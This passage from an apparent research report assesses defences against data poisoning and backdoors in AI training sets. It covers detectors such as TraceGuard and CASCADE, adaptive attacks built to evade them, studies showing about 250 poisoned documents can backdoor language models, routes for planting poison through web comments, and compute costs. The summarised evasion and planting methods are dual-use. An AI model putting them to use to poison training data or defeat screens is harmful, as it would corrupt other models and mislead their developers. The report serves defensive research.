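TraceGuard removed about eight times as much of CC3M from the mixture as when CC3M was on its own, probably because it ranks samples against the rest of the dataset. Web captions often describe their images loosely, so they look more suspicious next to carefully written ones. The same could happen to any minority source in a large dataset, such as captions in a less common language or pictures from a specialist website.

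A developer could avoid some of this by screening each source separately. However, if an attacker had spread 300 poisoned pairs evenly over ten sources, each source would contain only 30, and a method that looks for repeated patterns might miss them.

The amount removed also doesn't show whether there was an attack. TraceGuard removed 5% of clean CC3M data and 5% of a CC3M sample poisoned with BadCLIP++. Even when no group of samples stands out, it removes the top 1% of its ranking, so it can't report that a dataset is clean.

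### Attacks designed to pass the screen

An attacker who knows how the screen works can try to evade it. Chen and colleagues tested three such adaptive attacks on CASCADE, each designed to weaken one or both of its signals. Catching all the poison from these attacks required removing 8.8% to 11.4% of the clean data, compared with an average of 5.8% for ordinary attacks. After training on the screened data, the attack success rate was 8.5% to 11.0%, compared with 78.7% to 90.3% without a screen.

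CASCADE still stopped most of the attack, but an ASR of around 10% is far higher than the 0.12% average for ordinary attacks. If the screen had caught every poisoned pair, the ASR should have been close to zero, so the cut-off used for training probably let some poison through. A stricter cut-off would have caught it all.

Li and colleagues gave their attackers full knowledge of TraceGuard. The table shows one disguised version of each of three attacks. The ASR without a screen indicates whether the disguise weakened the attack.

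| Attack | Recall | ASR without screen | ASR after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 100% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++, disguised | 1% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| MP-Nav, original | 100% | 94.3% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav, disguised | 75% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Text-guided backdoor, original | 100% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
| Text-guided backdoor, disguised | 12.7% | 33.9% | 16.5% |

For BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, the disguise that hid the poison also ruined the attack. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that poisoned samples must share something to change the model. Simpler disguises left both attacks strong, but TraceGuard caught all of their poison.

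The text-guided backdoor is a counterexample, because its disguised version got past TraceGuard without becoming weaker on average, although results varied widely between training runs. The failed disguises are also limited evidence of safety. They show that a few methods of evasion didn't work, but a more skilful attacker might find one that does.

### Failures without a disguise

TraceGuard can also fail when the attacker doesn't try to evade it. In the main comparison, it caught all of the BadCLIP++ poison at a poison rate of about 0.3%. But when Li and colleagues built new datasets to test different rates, TraceGuard caught none of the poison at any of the four rates they tried between 0% and 5%. It still removed 10% of each dataset, so removing samples at random would have worked better.

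The paper doesn't explain why the two experiments disagree. The researchers drew new samples for each rate and recalculated all the rankings, so the result may depend heavily on which clean samples surround the poison. This is a serious problem for developers because web attackers are most likely to use low poison rates.

Higher poisoning rates caused problems too. TraceGuard caught all of the concept-guided backdoor's poisoned samples when they made up 10% of the data, but only 3.4% of them when they made up 20%. Against TokenSwap, an attack that disrupts how a vision-language model relates objects to one another, TraceGuard caught all the poisoned samples at a rate of 25% but also removed a third of the clean data.

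Changing the encoder can increase false positives as well as lower recall. With OpenCLIP's encoder instead of the default, TraceGuard still caught all of the MP-Nav poison, but the share of clean data it removed rose from 4.5% to 53.3%. Three of the 19 attacks gave identical results with every encoder, so a developer who tested only those three would have missed the problem.

Several attackers may also poison the same dataset. Li and colleagues put 600 poisoned pairs from two or four attacks into a dataset of 100,000. When half the poisoned pairs came from the patch backdoor and half from BadCLIP++, TraceGuard caught all of the BadCLIP++ pairs but only 4.7% of the patch pairs, leaving about 286 poisoned pairs in the dataset. When they added two more attacks, TraceGuard caught at least 90% of the patch pairs but missed almost all of the BadCLIP++ pairs.

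TraceGuard removes only one group of suspicious samples, because merging it with the alternative groups could add unrelated clean data. Removing only one group may be why one attack can hide another. A developer could screen the remaining data again, but each pass would probably remove more clean samples.

### Testing a screen with planted samples

A developer can't measure recall on real data, because nobody knows which samples are poisoned. One solution is to plant some harmless test poison in a copy of the dataset and count how much of it the screen removes. A test could work like this:

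1. Choose several known types of attack, including some with true captions and some without a trigger, and create samples with new triggers and targets.
2. Plant them in copies of the dataset at several rates, first one attack at a time and then together.
3. Run the screen with the settings intended for the real data, and record the recall for each attack.
4. Run the same screen on a copy without planted samples, and compare how much it removes from each source.
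5. Train small trial models on the planted data before and after screening, and measure the ASR and accuracy of each.

The unscreened trial model is necessary because if an attack fails without a screen, its failure with one isn't evidence that the screen works. One of Li and colleagues' 19 attacks had an attack success rate of only 0.02% before any screening, so they treated it as a control. Training a model on the data with all the planted samples removed also helps, because it shows what a perfect screen would achieve.

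Each trial should include several training runs. Li and colleagues report that TokenSwap's attack success rate after screening was 39.2% in their main comparison and 6.3% in a later controlled experiment. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

A small trial can't match both the number of poisoned pairs in the full dataset and their rate. Planting 300 pairs in a sample of 3 million gives a poison rate of 0.01%, but the same 300 pairs in a dataset of 5 billion give a rate of 0.000006%. At that lower rate, the sample would contain less than one poisoned pair. The number of pairs affects whether the model learns the backdoor, while the rate can affect whether the detector finds it. The developer could therefore test detection on a copy of the full dataset and use the smaller sample to test training.

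Like a scoring model, the trial model has to be large enough to learn the backdoor. A low ASR in a very small model may be weak evidence that the ASR will be low in the victim model.

It is safer to plant the test samples in separate copies of the dataset, even though planting them in the real one would take only one screening, after which any that remained could be deleted. TraceGuard missed most of the patch poison when BadCLIP++ was also present, so samples planted in the real dataset could hide a real attack in the same way. Using separate copies also ensures that the victim model never trains on the test poison.

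### What a perfect test result proves

Suppose the screen catches all $m$ planted samples. If its true miss rate is $p$ and each sample is an independent trial, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^m$. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the miss rate:

$$(1-p)^m=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{m}$$

If the screen catches all of 300 planted samples, the developer can be 95% confident, by the statistical rule of three, that it misses no more than 1% of such samples. If it catches all of 3,000, the limit is 0.1%. If it misses three of 300, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

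A limit on the miss rate doesn't limit the number of poisoned samples that remain. A screen that misses 1% of poisoned pairs would leave three if the data contained 300, but 300 if it contained 30,000.

The rule also applies only to samples like the planted ones. If every test used a patch trigger, a perfect result doesn't show whether the screen would catch BadCLIP++ or an unpublished attack. Even for the same type of attack, 300 samples with one trigger are not 300 independent trials, because a detector often catches or misses them as a group, as TraceGuard did with BadCLIP++. It would be better to plant many different triggers and targets and count how many of these attacks the screen stops.

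Counting whole attacks gives a much weaker guarantee. TraceGuard caught at least 90% of the poison in all 19 of its main tests. If those attacks were a random sample of what a developer might face, then under the rule TraceGuard could still catch less than 90% of the poison in up to about 16% of attacks. But researchers choose attacks they already know about, and a real attacker can choose one that the screen handles badly.

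The developer can look for some unknown backdoors in the trial model with the kind of pattern search Huang and colleagues ran for the birthday cake caption. The cake pattern worked on 92.4% of images, while two searches for a caption about great white sharks produced patterns that worked on only 45.4% and 13.1%. This strengthens the case that the cake pictures had created a backdoor, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the cake search started from a picture of the cake and the shark searches started from random noise. Each search needs a target caption, so a developer who doesn't know the attacker's target would have to run it for many captions.

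## Filtering text for frontier language models

Frontier language models learn mostly from text, and most detectors for image-caption data don't transfer to it easily. CLIPScore, CASCADE and TraceGuard all compare images with captions, but plain text has no images. Developers have had more success with topic filtering, which removes documents about a named subject such as biological weapons. Their success shows that screening hundreds of millions of documents is practical. But topic filtering is easier than screening for poison because the developer knows what to look for.

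### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model stays ignorant of a subject if its training data contains almost nothing about it. The paper focused on knowledge related to biological weapons, which it measured with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on topics such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions are fairly harmless but stand in for more dangerous knowledge.

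The filter begins with a keyword search. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, extracted terms from 24,453 papers on the unwanted subject. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the work, says in its summary of *Deep Ignorance* that the list has about 6,000 terms. Any document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training set. This rule cleared 91.58% of the documents for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict web text, and 90.64% of those for annealing, a shorter stage on more specialised text. The search runs on ordinary processors and needs no neural network.

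A classifier then processes the remaining documents. It has to distinguish, for example, between a hospital leaflet and a paper on making a virus more infectious when both contain the word "pathogen". O'Brien and colleagues trained ModernBERT-Large, a small model, on 198,184 labelled documents, including papers that experts had already sorted into risky and general biology.

The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data. For another, the "strong" filter removed every document that the keyword search flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak" filter did the same for pretraining, but in the annealing data it kept flagged documents that the classifier labeled harmless, so it removed only 4.96% of the annealing documents. The team replaced the removed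 documents with flagged documents that the classifier had labeled harmless, to keep the amount of science about the same.

A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judges each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above chance.

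Scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading hardly changed, although EleutherAI reports that the strong filter slightly reduced general knowledge. Even after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, the filtered models still knew less about the subject than the unfiltered one. But they could use a relevant passage in the prompt almost as well as the unfiltered model could.

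### What the filtering took

The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the FLOP that went into training the model. The strong filter did not use the classifier, so it needed less compute but discarded more harmless text.

The whole filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, a larger share of the time than the 0.83% figure suggests. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, training one model required about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, which would take the same chips about eight days at 40% of their top speed. Filtering would therefore take almost a fifth as long as training. Part of that time may have gone on searching for keywords and moving data, which don't need expensive chips. Still, a developer who budgets only for FLOP could underestimate the cost of filtering.

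The human work behind the filter came largely from an earlier project, WMDP, and the filter relied on papers from its datasets. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's makers spent more than $200,000 on its tests and datasets. That is a lot for a small research group but very little for a frontier developer. The labels can also be reused for many models.

These models were small by frontier standards and had not been trained as chatbots. The researchers tested only one subject, mostly with multiple-choice questions. The filter worked in this setting and took little compute, but the results can't show how much a frontier model would infer from the text that remains.

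### Anthropic's more cautious view

Anthropic published its own filtering study in 2025. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford describe that study and Deep Ignorance as showing that document filtering is highly effective at suppressing knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, later reported less encouraging results. When the company removed only text directly about chemical and biological weapons, the models' abilities in those areas changed little. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought a filter strong enough to work would probably have to remove a very wide range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research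 with search tools. The Deep Ignorance models did well when given relevant passages in the prompt, which supports that concern. Anthropic chose to rely on classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers.

A Deep Ignorance co-author replied that Wei had left out the details needed to judge his conclusion. The co-author asked whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a more careful pipeline, and whether it had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. The co-author also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on neighbouring subjects, since in the co-author's experience this prevents most of the damage to a model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

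The author also suggested a way to avoid much of the trade-off. A developer could train a model on filtered data and release it to the general public, then train a copy further on the removed text and offer that copy only to registered scientists. This would take some extra computing, but the scientists would have a model with the biology knowledge they need.

Both accounts could be accurate. It may be much easier to keep a model with 6.9 billion parameters ignorant enough to fail a quiz than to keep a frontier model ignorant, because a frontier model can reason around gaps in its knowledge. Wei objected that filtering makes models less useful, and he didn't say that it takes too much computing. The loss he describes is specific to filtering by topic, because the same text teaches both medicine and weapons. A screen for poisoned samples wouldn't need to remove an entire science, although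 its mistakes could still be concentrated in one subject.

### Removing single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole article, even if the only unwanted material is one paragraph about an epidemic in a long history of a city. Rathi and Radford instead labelled every token and kept their models from learning to predict the unwanted ones. In one version the model could still read those tokens as context, and in another a blank marker replaced them.

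The researchers' models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the compute to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with medical tokens removed, and about one thirtieth to match the largest model trained with document filtering. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

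The largest token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. In a separate test, the researchers varied the strictness of the filters to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering removed less knowledge of biology than document filtering did. This eases the trade-off that worried Wei, at least in the 521-million-parameter models used for this test, which were about a thirteenth the size of those in Deep Ignorance.

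Rathi and Radford report that their token classifiers used a small fraction of the computing needed for pretraining. Accurate labels helped, but an inaccurate classifier could still work if the developer set it to remove more text and trained for longer. A poison screen could likewise delete a suspicious passage and keep the rest of the page, so each false alarm would remove less data, though the screen would still have to find the passage.

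### When removing text makes models worse

Even text that looks worthless can be useful to a large model. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The loosest filter kept about half of the text, and the strictest, a standard pipeline called DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the data many times.

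The models were tested on how well they predicted other, mostly cleaner text. The smallest models did better when trained on filtered text. But with at least 330 million parameters and enough training, models trained on the unfiltered sample did better than those trained on any of the five filtered versions.

The researchers estimate that with around 10³⁰ FLOP of training compute, a developer that has all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection might do best without filtering. That much compute is more than 40 million times what was used to train a Deep Ignorance model, so quality filters should remain useful for some time. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest sample had about 10 billion tokens.

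Mohri and colleagues also added junk to the sample, including strings of random letters and web pages with their words in random order. Large models trained for long enough did almost as well as before, and sometimes better. This doesn't show that models would tolerate poison, because poisoned documents, unlike random junk, all teach the model the same association. The researchers acknowledge that someone could write harmful text that looks like good text. They say they don't find large amounts of it in Common Crawl, but that doesn't rule out a few hundred planted documents.

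Their findings do affect how much false positives matter. A developer who already discards 98% of a crawl can easily replace a few good documents that a poison screen removes by mistake. If developers eventually have enough compute to train on the whole crawl, they will have no spare text to replace those documents.

### Why poison is harder to find than a topic

Deep Ignorance used little compute because its keyword search cleared more than 90% of the documents. The keywords came from papers on the unwanted subject. A developer looking for poison can't make such a list, because the trigger could be any phrase and the document around it could be about anything.

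Without the keyword search, the classifier would have to read every document. If all documents were the same length, its share of training compute would rise from 0.83% to about 10%. The share would probably be lower in practice, because long documents are more likely to contain two of the listed terms. It would also fall if the developer used the same classifier to screen data for a larger model. Ten per cent of training compute is a significant amount, but screening would still be possible.

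Training the classifier would be a bigger problem. O'Brien and colleagues had nearly 200,000 labelled examples. A developer can collect examples of known attacks, but a classifier trained on them may not recognise a new attack.

Poisoned documents that slip past a filter also do more damage than missed virology documents. A model learns virology from a large number of documents, so it will still know little about the subject if the filter misses a few, but a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor.

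### How many poisoned documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough.

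The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest, so the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their data. As in Carlini and Terzis's tests on CLIP, the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches a model's language from English to German, and in fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset.

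Frontier models are larger and trained on much more text, so applying the result to them is still an extrapolation. The gibberish attack may also be easier to screen for than most, since each poisoned document contained hundreds of random tokens. Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, so 250 is the number that has to get past a screen, and an attacker may have to publish many more. If an attacker published 1,000, a screen would need to catch at least 90% of them to leave no more than 100.

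A developer might hope that later training on clean data would remove a backdoor. After pretraining, developers usually train a model on carefully chosen examples of helpful and safe answers. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested this on models with up to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens with four kinds of attack:

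- producing gibberish after a trigger
- revealing the text of the prompt after a trigger
- obeying harmful requests after a trigger
- favouring one product over another, or stating a false fact, without any trigger

Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after the later training. The exception was the attack meant to make the model obey harmful requests. The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens, about a million, were poisoned.

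In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors planted in pretraining could survive clean later training in models with up to 4 billion parameters that act as software agents. They also found that the backdoors worked more often in the larger models. In Souly and colleagues' tests, however, further training on clean web text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Later training may therefore help, but a developer can't rely on it to replace screening.

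### What gets through existing curation

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text from a stranger's comment on a web page would end up in a training set. They replaced existing comments in Common Crawl's archived copies of web pages with their own text, then ran the pages through the curation pipeline of Dolma 3, an open dataset. Each percentage in the table is a share of what remained after the previous step.

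| Step | Share remaining |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

On pages with comments, the pipeline removed about 96% of the planted text. An attacker would therefore have to plant about 25 comments for each one that reached the training set. That makes an attack harder, but the filters were not removing comments for being poisoned. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed the last three steps, compared with 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a difference the researchers did not consider significant.

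The true survival rate could be higher or lower. Websites may block automated comments in ways that an archived page doesn't reveal, and other developers use different filters. An attacker who studied a public pipeline could choose pages that were likely to pass its filters.

Graf and colleagues then trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing planted questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, so most of the effect disappeared. The larger models lost more of it than the smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for backdoors. One possible reason is that fine-tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, while a backdoor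 has no effect until its trigger appears.

The researchers suggest some defences that don't require knowing the trigger. A developer could remove comments before training or filter them separately from the main text. They could also be more suspicious of pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare copies of a page from different crawls to check what visitors have added. These steps need little computing. Their main drawback is lost data, since comments and forum posts can contain useful answers.

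Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the poison from gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. Rewriting also takes far more computing than running a small classifier, because the model has to generate every document again.

Deliberately faulty text is already reaching web archives. Some opponents of AI run tools that feed crawlers endless generated pages, or text and code with hidden mistakes. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 564 distinct documents from three sites using such tools in Common Crawl. One page had also reached FineWeb, a published training dataset.

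They then ran code from one of these services through a public code-filtering pipeline. About two thirds of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of real code. For another tool, only 16.4% of the generated text passed curation at first, but a trivial change to its punctuation raised this to 91.9%. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the filters check a document's format but not its correctness.

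These tools are meant to waste crawlers' time or make models less accurate. The errors they produce are varied and share no trigger, so a few hundred such documents are unlikely to create a backdoor. But the tools show that people are willing to plant bad data and that ordinary filters can miss it.

### Detectors for poisoned text

Nobody seems to have published both the recall of a poison screen for pretraining-scale text and the compute it needs. The closest tests, which mostly had poor results, used smaller fine-tuning datasets or web text that a model retrieves while answering a question.

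Many text filters use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Strange strings of characters have high perplexity, so removing high-perplexity text should catch crude triggers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test of this method on poisoned fine-tuning data. With the false-positive rate limited to 5%, the filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none of the poison whose trigger was a meaning rather than a fixed string. The poisoned text was easier to predict than the clean text.

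*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes the same problem with web text that AI research assistants retrieve. The poisoned passages were more fluent than what ordinary people had written, so a filter for high-perplexity text would have removed genuine comments and kept the poisoned passages.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* also reports a promising result from ranking examples by loss after fine-tuning a model on the poisoned data for two epochs. The researchers treated high loss as suspicious, which gave an AUROC of 0.029 on one dataset and 0.000 on two others. An AUROC of zero means that every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one, so treating low loss as suspicious would separate them perfectly on those two datasets and give an AUROC of 0.971 on the other.

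Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on the same pattern in image classifiers, which learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. A scoring model trained on the suspect data might therefore work for text too. But the test compared equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples. Models also quickly learn cookie notices, software licences and other text that appears on thousands of web pages, and these could greatly outnumber the poison among the documents with the lowest loss. The difference between poisoned and clean text may also be smaller when a model is trained on each document only once.

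In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most versions of three general-purpose anomaly detectors caught no poison in fine-tuning data from crowdsourced contributors, and a language model that judged the quality of each example also helped little. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that filters which stopped standard poisoning of fine-tuning data could not reliably stop a new attack, even when the defender knew exactly how it worked.

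TraceGuard's results on image-caption data look far better, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Li and colleagues tested a detector they had designed. The text studies mostly tested existing detectors against attacks the researchers had just invented, so they had less reason to tune the detectors. A detector designed for poisoned text might do better, but it would need testing at the low poison rates of web data.

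Having a language model read all the training data is expensive, but a developer can limit what it reads. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, checking every page that a research assistant retrieved would have raised costs by 33% to 61%. Checking only text written by users, such as forum posts, would have added 7% to 11% to the number of model calls. A developer filtering training data could similarly reserve the most expensive checks for comments and forums. This would miss poison on websites that the attacker owns, so the developer would still need a cheaper screen for the rest of the data.

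## Calculating the cost at frontier scale

Running one small model over the training data adds very little to the compute of a frontier training run, but training a second large model on the data, or asking a large model to reason about every sample, can add a great deal. A developer can estimate the added compute before building anything, because a few quantities account for most of this difference.

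### The share of training compute

A neural network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token, or 2 FLOP. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes about another 4.

Suppose that the scoring model has $n$ parameters, the victim model has $N$, and the dataset has $D$ tokens. The screen scores a fraction $f$ of the data, and training makes $E$ passes over it. Then

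$$\text{scoring}\approx 2nDf,\qquad \text{training}\approx 6NDE,\qquad \frac{\text{scoring}}{\text{training}}\approx\frac{nf}{3NE}$$

The size of the dataset doesn't change the ratio of screening compute to training compute, because a dataset 1,000 times larger needs 1,000 times as much scoring and 1,000 times as much training. The ratio depends on how large the scoring model is compared with the victim model.

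| Screen | Scoring model | Victim model | Passes in training | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small classifier processes all the data | 0.4 billion parameters | 100 billion | 1 | 0.13% |
| A vision-language model judges every sample | 7 billion | 100 billion | 1 | 2.3% |
| An encoder scores data for a CLIP model of its own size | same as victim | same as scoring model | 32 | 1.0% |

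The published timings for DAO, the detector that looks for isolated images, closely match the formula. Huang and colleagues trained their scoring model for 30 passes, so scoring should take 1/90 of the training compute, or 1.1%. They measured about one GPU-hour for scoring and 100 for training, a ratio of about 1%.

The formula can also underestimate the compute needed. The Deep Ignorance classifier had about 0.4 billion parameters and processed roughly a twelfth of the documents for a victim model with 6.9 billion. The formula gives 0.16% of training compute, but O'Brien and colleagues estimated 0.83%. Flagged documents were probably longer than average, which would explain part of the gap. A developer should therefore allow for several times more compute than the formula gives, though even five times the first figure in the table is only 0.7% of training compute.

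For vision-language models, the number of tokens can matter as much as the number of parameters. The formula assumes that the scoring model and the victim model process the same tokens, but asking several questions about an image can require several passes, and each token of the answer also takes about $2n$ FLOP. If the 7-billion-parameter model wrote ten tokens for each one it read, its share would rise from 2.3% to about 26%. The DeepSeek-R1 experiment, in which the model reasoned at length about each sample, is therefore a poor guide to how much compute screening generally needs, because a model that answers only "yes" or "no" needs far less.

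A developer can also run the larger model on only part of the data. If the 0.4-billion-parameter classifier scored everything and the vision-language model checked the most suspicious 5%, the two together would take about 0.25% of the training compute. The larger model could correct the classifier's false alarms, but it would not catch poisoned samples that the classifier had left out of that 5%.

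### Training a scoring model first

The cost is much higher if the scoring model has to learn the backdoor first, as in Huang and colleagues' method. If the scoring model trains for $E_s$ passes and then scores all the data, the added share is

$$\frac{6nDE_s+2nD}{6NDE}=\frac{nE_s}{NE}+\frac{n}{3NE}$$

If the scoring model and the victim model are the same size and train for equally long, the first term is 1. Screening then roughly doubles the total compute, and scoring the data adds little. The table shows how much compute a smaller scoring model saves when the victim model trains for 32 passes.

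| Size of scoring model | Passes it trains for | Added compute |
|---|---|---|
| Same as victim | 32 | 101% |
| One tenth | 32 | 10.1% |
| One tenth | 8 | 2.6% |
| One hundredth | 32 | 1.0% |

Shortening the scoring model's training risks weakening the detector. SafeCLIP's training procedure includes a detection step, which Huang and colleagues ran after six passes. It had an AUROC of 0.83 on the patch backdoor, compared with 0.999 for DAO after 30 passes. SafeCLIP and DAO use different scores, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shorter training. But a developer who wants to use eight passes should first check that the detector still works.

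Training the scoring model on a random tenth of the data would also cut the cost by about 90%. But if the dataset contained 300 poisoned pairs, only about 30 would end up in the sample. The scoring model might not learn the backdoor from so few, and the detector could then miss all 300.

The cost of screening per model falls if the developer trains several models on the same data, because they can all use the same list of removed samples. A screen that adds 10% to the compute of one training run adds about 2% to the total compute for five such runs.

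### From measured times to 5 billion pairs

Published timings for these detectors cover millions of image-caption pairs at most. The last column of the table gives estimates for 5 billion pairs, calculated by assuming that time grows in proportion to the data.

| Step | Measured time | Hardware | At 5 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAO: scoring | 15 minutes for 2.3 million pairs | four A100s | about 2,200 GPU-hours |
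| DAO: training the scoring model | about 100 GPU-hours for 2.3 million pairs | A100s | about 217,000 GPU-hours |
| Cognitive Distillation: scoring | 11.2 hours for 2.3 million pairs | four A100s | about 97,000 GPU-hours |
| CASCADE: detection | 12 minutes for 3.3 million pairs | four RTX 4090s | about 1,200 GPU-hours |
| TraceGuard: all timed stages | 3.2 to 3.9 hours for 591,753 samples | H100 NVLs | about 27,000 to 33,000 machine-hours |

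Cognitive Distillation, which searches for a mask for every image, takes about 45 times as long as DAO's scoring. It also needs a trained model, which takes additional time to train. CASCADE avoids this training by using ready-made models. Chen and colleagues ran it on RTX 4090s, which are consumer graphics cards, so the hours in the table are not directly comparable.

Li and colleagues list six H100 NVL chips as their hardware but don't say how many each timed run of TraceGuard used. Screening 5 billion pairs would take 27,000 to 33,000 GPU-hours if each run used one chip, or about 160,000 to 200,000 if each used all six. They also timed the stages separately rather than as a complete run, so a real screen could take longer.

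A developer could probably train DAO's scoring model in fewer than the estimated 217,000 GPU-hours. That estimate assumes 30 passes over 5 billion pairs, or 150 billion training samples. Gadre and colleagues trained their large CLIP models on 12.8 billion samples, less than a tenth as many. Training on 12.8 billion samples would take about 18,600 GPU-hours at the speed Huang and colleagues measured, and the scoring model would process each pair about 2.6 times. With so few passes, it might miss a weak backdoor, although a victim model trained for equally few passes would also be less likely to learn it.

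There is some evidence that training time grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data. Huang and colleagues needed about 400 GPU-hours to train each model on Conceptual 12M, four times as many as on CC3M. The full Conceptual 12M is nearly four times as large as the full CC3M, although expired links reduced the number of pairs they could download. Both datasets are far smaller than 5 billion pairs.

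### Searching for neighbours among billions

The hardest step to extrapolate is TraceGuard's search for the most similar images and captions in the whole dataset. Comparing every image with every other one takes $D^2$ comparisons, where $D$ is now the number of images, so doubling the dataset quadruples the work.

Comparing each of 5 billion images with all the others takes about 25 billion billion comparisons. CLIP ViT-B/32 represents each image as 512 numbers, so one comparison takes about 1,000 FLOP and the whole search about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, slightly more than it took to train one of the Deep Ignorance models. At 40% of an H100's top speed, the search would take about 18,000 GPU-hours for the images and the same again for the captions. A frontier developer could afford that, even if moving the data around made the search several times slower. But searching 50 billion image-caption pairs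 would take 100 times as long.

Li and colleagues use exact search only for datasets of up to 30,000 samples. For larger ones, they use HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which finds approximate neighbours by following links in a layered graph. The top layer contains only a few embeddings with long-distance links, and each lower layer contains more embeddings with shorter links. A search starts at the top, keeps moving to the linked embedding closest to the target, and drops down a layer when it can't get any closer. The search compares the target with only a small part of the dataset, but it can miss some true neighbours.

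Li and colleagues timed TraceGuard on datasets ranging from 512 to 591,753 samples. Doubling the dataset roughly doubled the time for computing embeddings and initial scores but increased the time for the later stages by only 60% to 70%. If both trends continued to 5 billion pairs, TraceGuard would need about 12,000 to 27,000 machine-hours, fewer than the linear estimate. But the slow growth of the later stages may partly reflect fixed start-up time, which matters little on large datasets. The researchers warn that their measurements don't establish how the time grows as datasets become very large. A dataset of 5 billion pairs would also be about 8,400 times the size of the largest one they tested.

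Memory is another reason for caution. At two bytes per number, the embeddings of 5 billion images take up about 5 terabytes, and those of their captions take up another 5. The team's six chips have 564 gigabytes of memory in total, so a developer would have to spread the embeddings over many machines. Each search would then have to cover several machines or risk missing neighbours.

Splitting the dataset into 10,000 separate parts would solve the memory problem and ensure that running time grows in proportion to the data. But it would probably make TraceGuard ineffective, because TraceGuard looks for patterns that many samples share. If an attacker had planted 300 poisoned pairs, most parts would contain none and the rest would rarely contain more than one.

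DAO avoids this problem by looking for images that are isolated within a random batch of 2,048, so scoring a batch takes the same time whether the dataset has 2.3 million images or 5 billion. CASCADE also avoids searching the whole dataset, because it compares each doubtful caption with the same 100 reference captions.

The linear time estimates for DAO and CASCADE are therefore safer, but they don't cover accuracy. A dataset of 5 billion pairs probably covers many more subjects than CC3M, so an ordinary photograph may have no close neighbour in a batch of 2,048. DAO could then flag more clean images, and the developer might need larger batches. Doubling the batch size doubles the number of distance calculations per image, although computing the embeddings takes no longer.

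### Converting the hours into money

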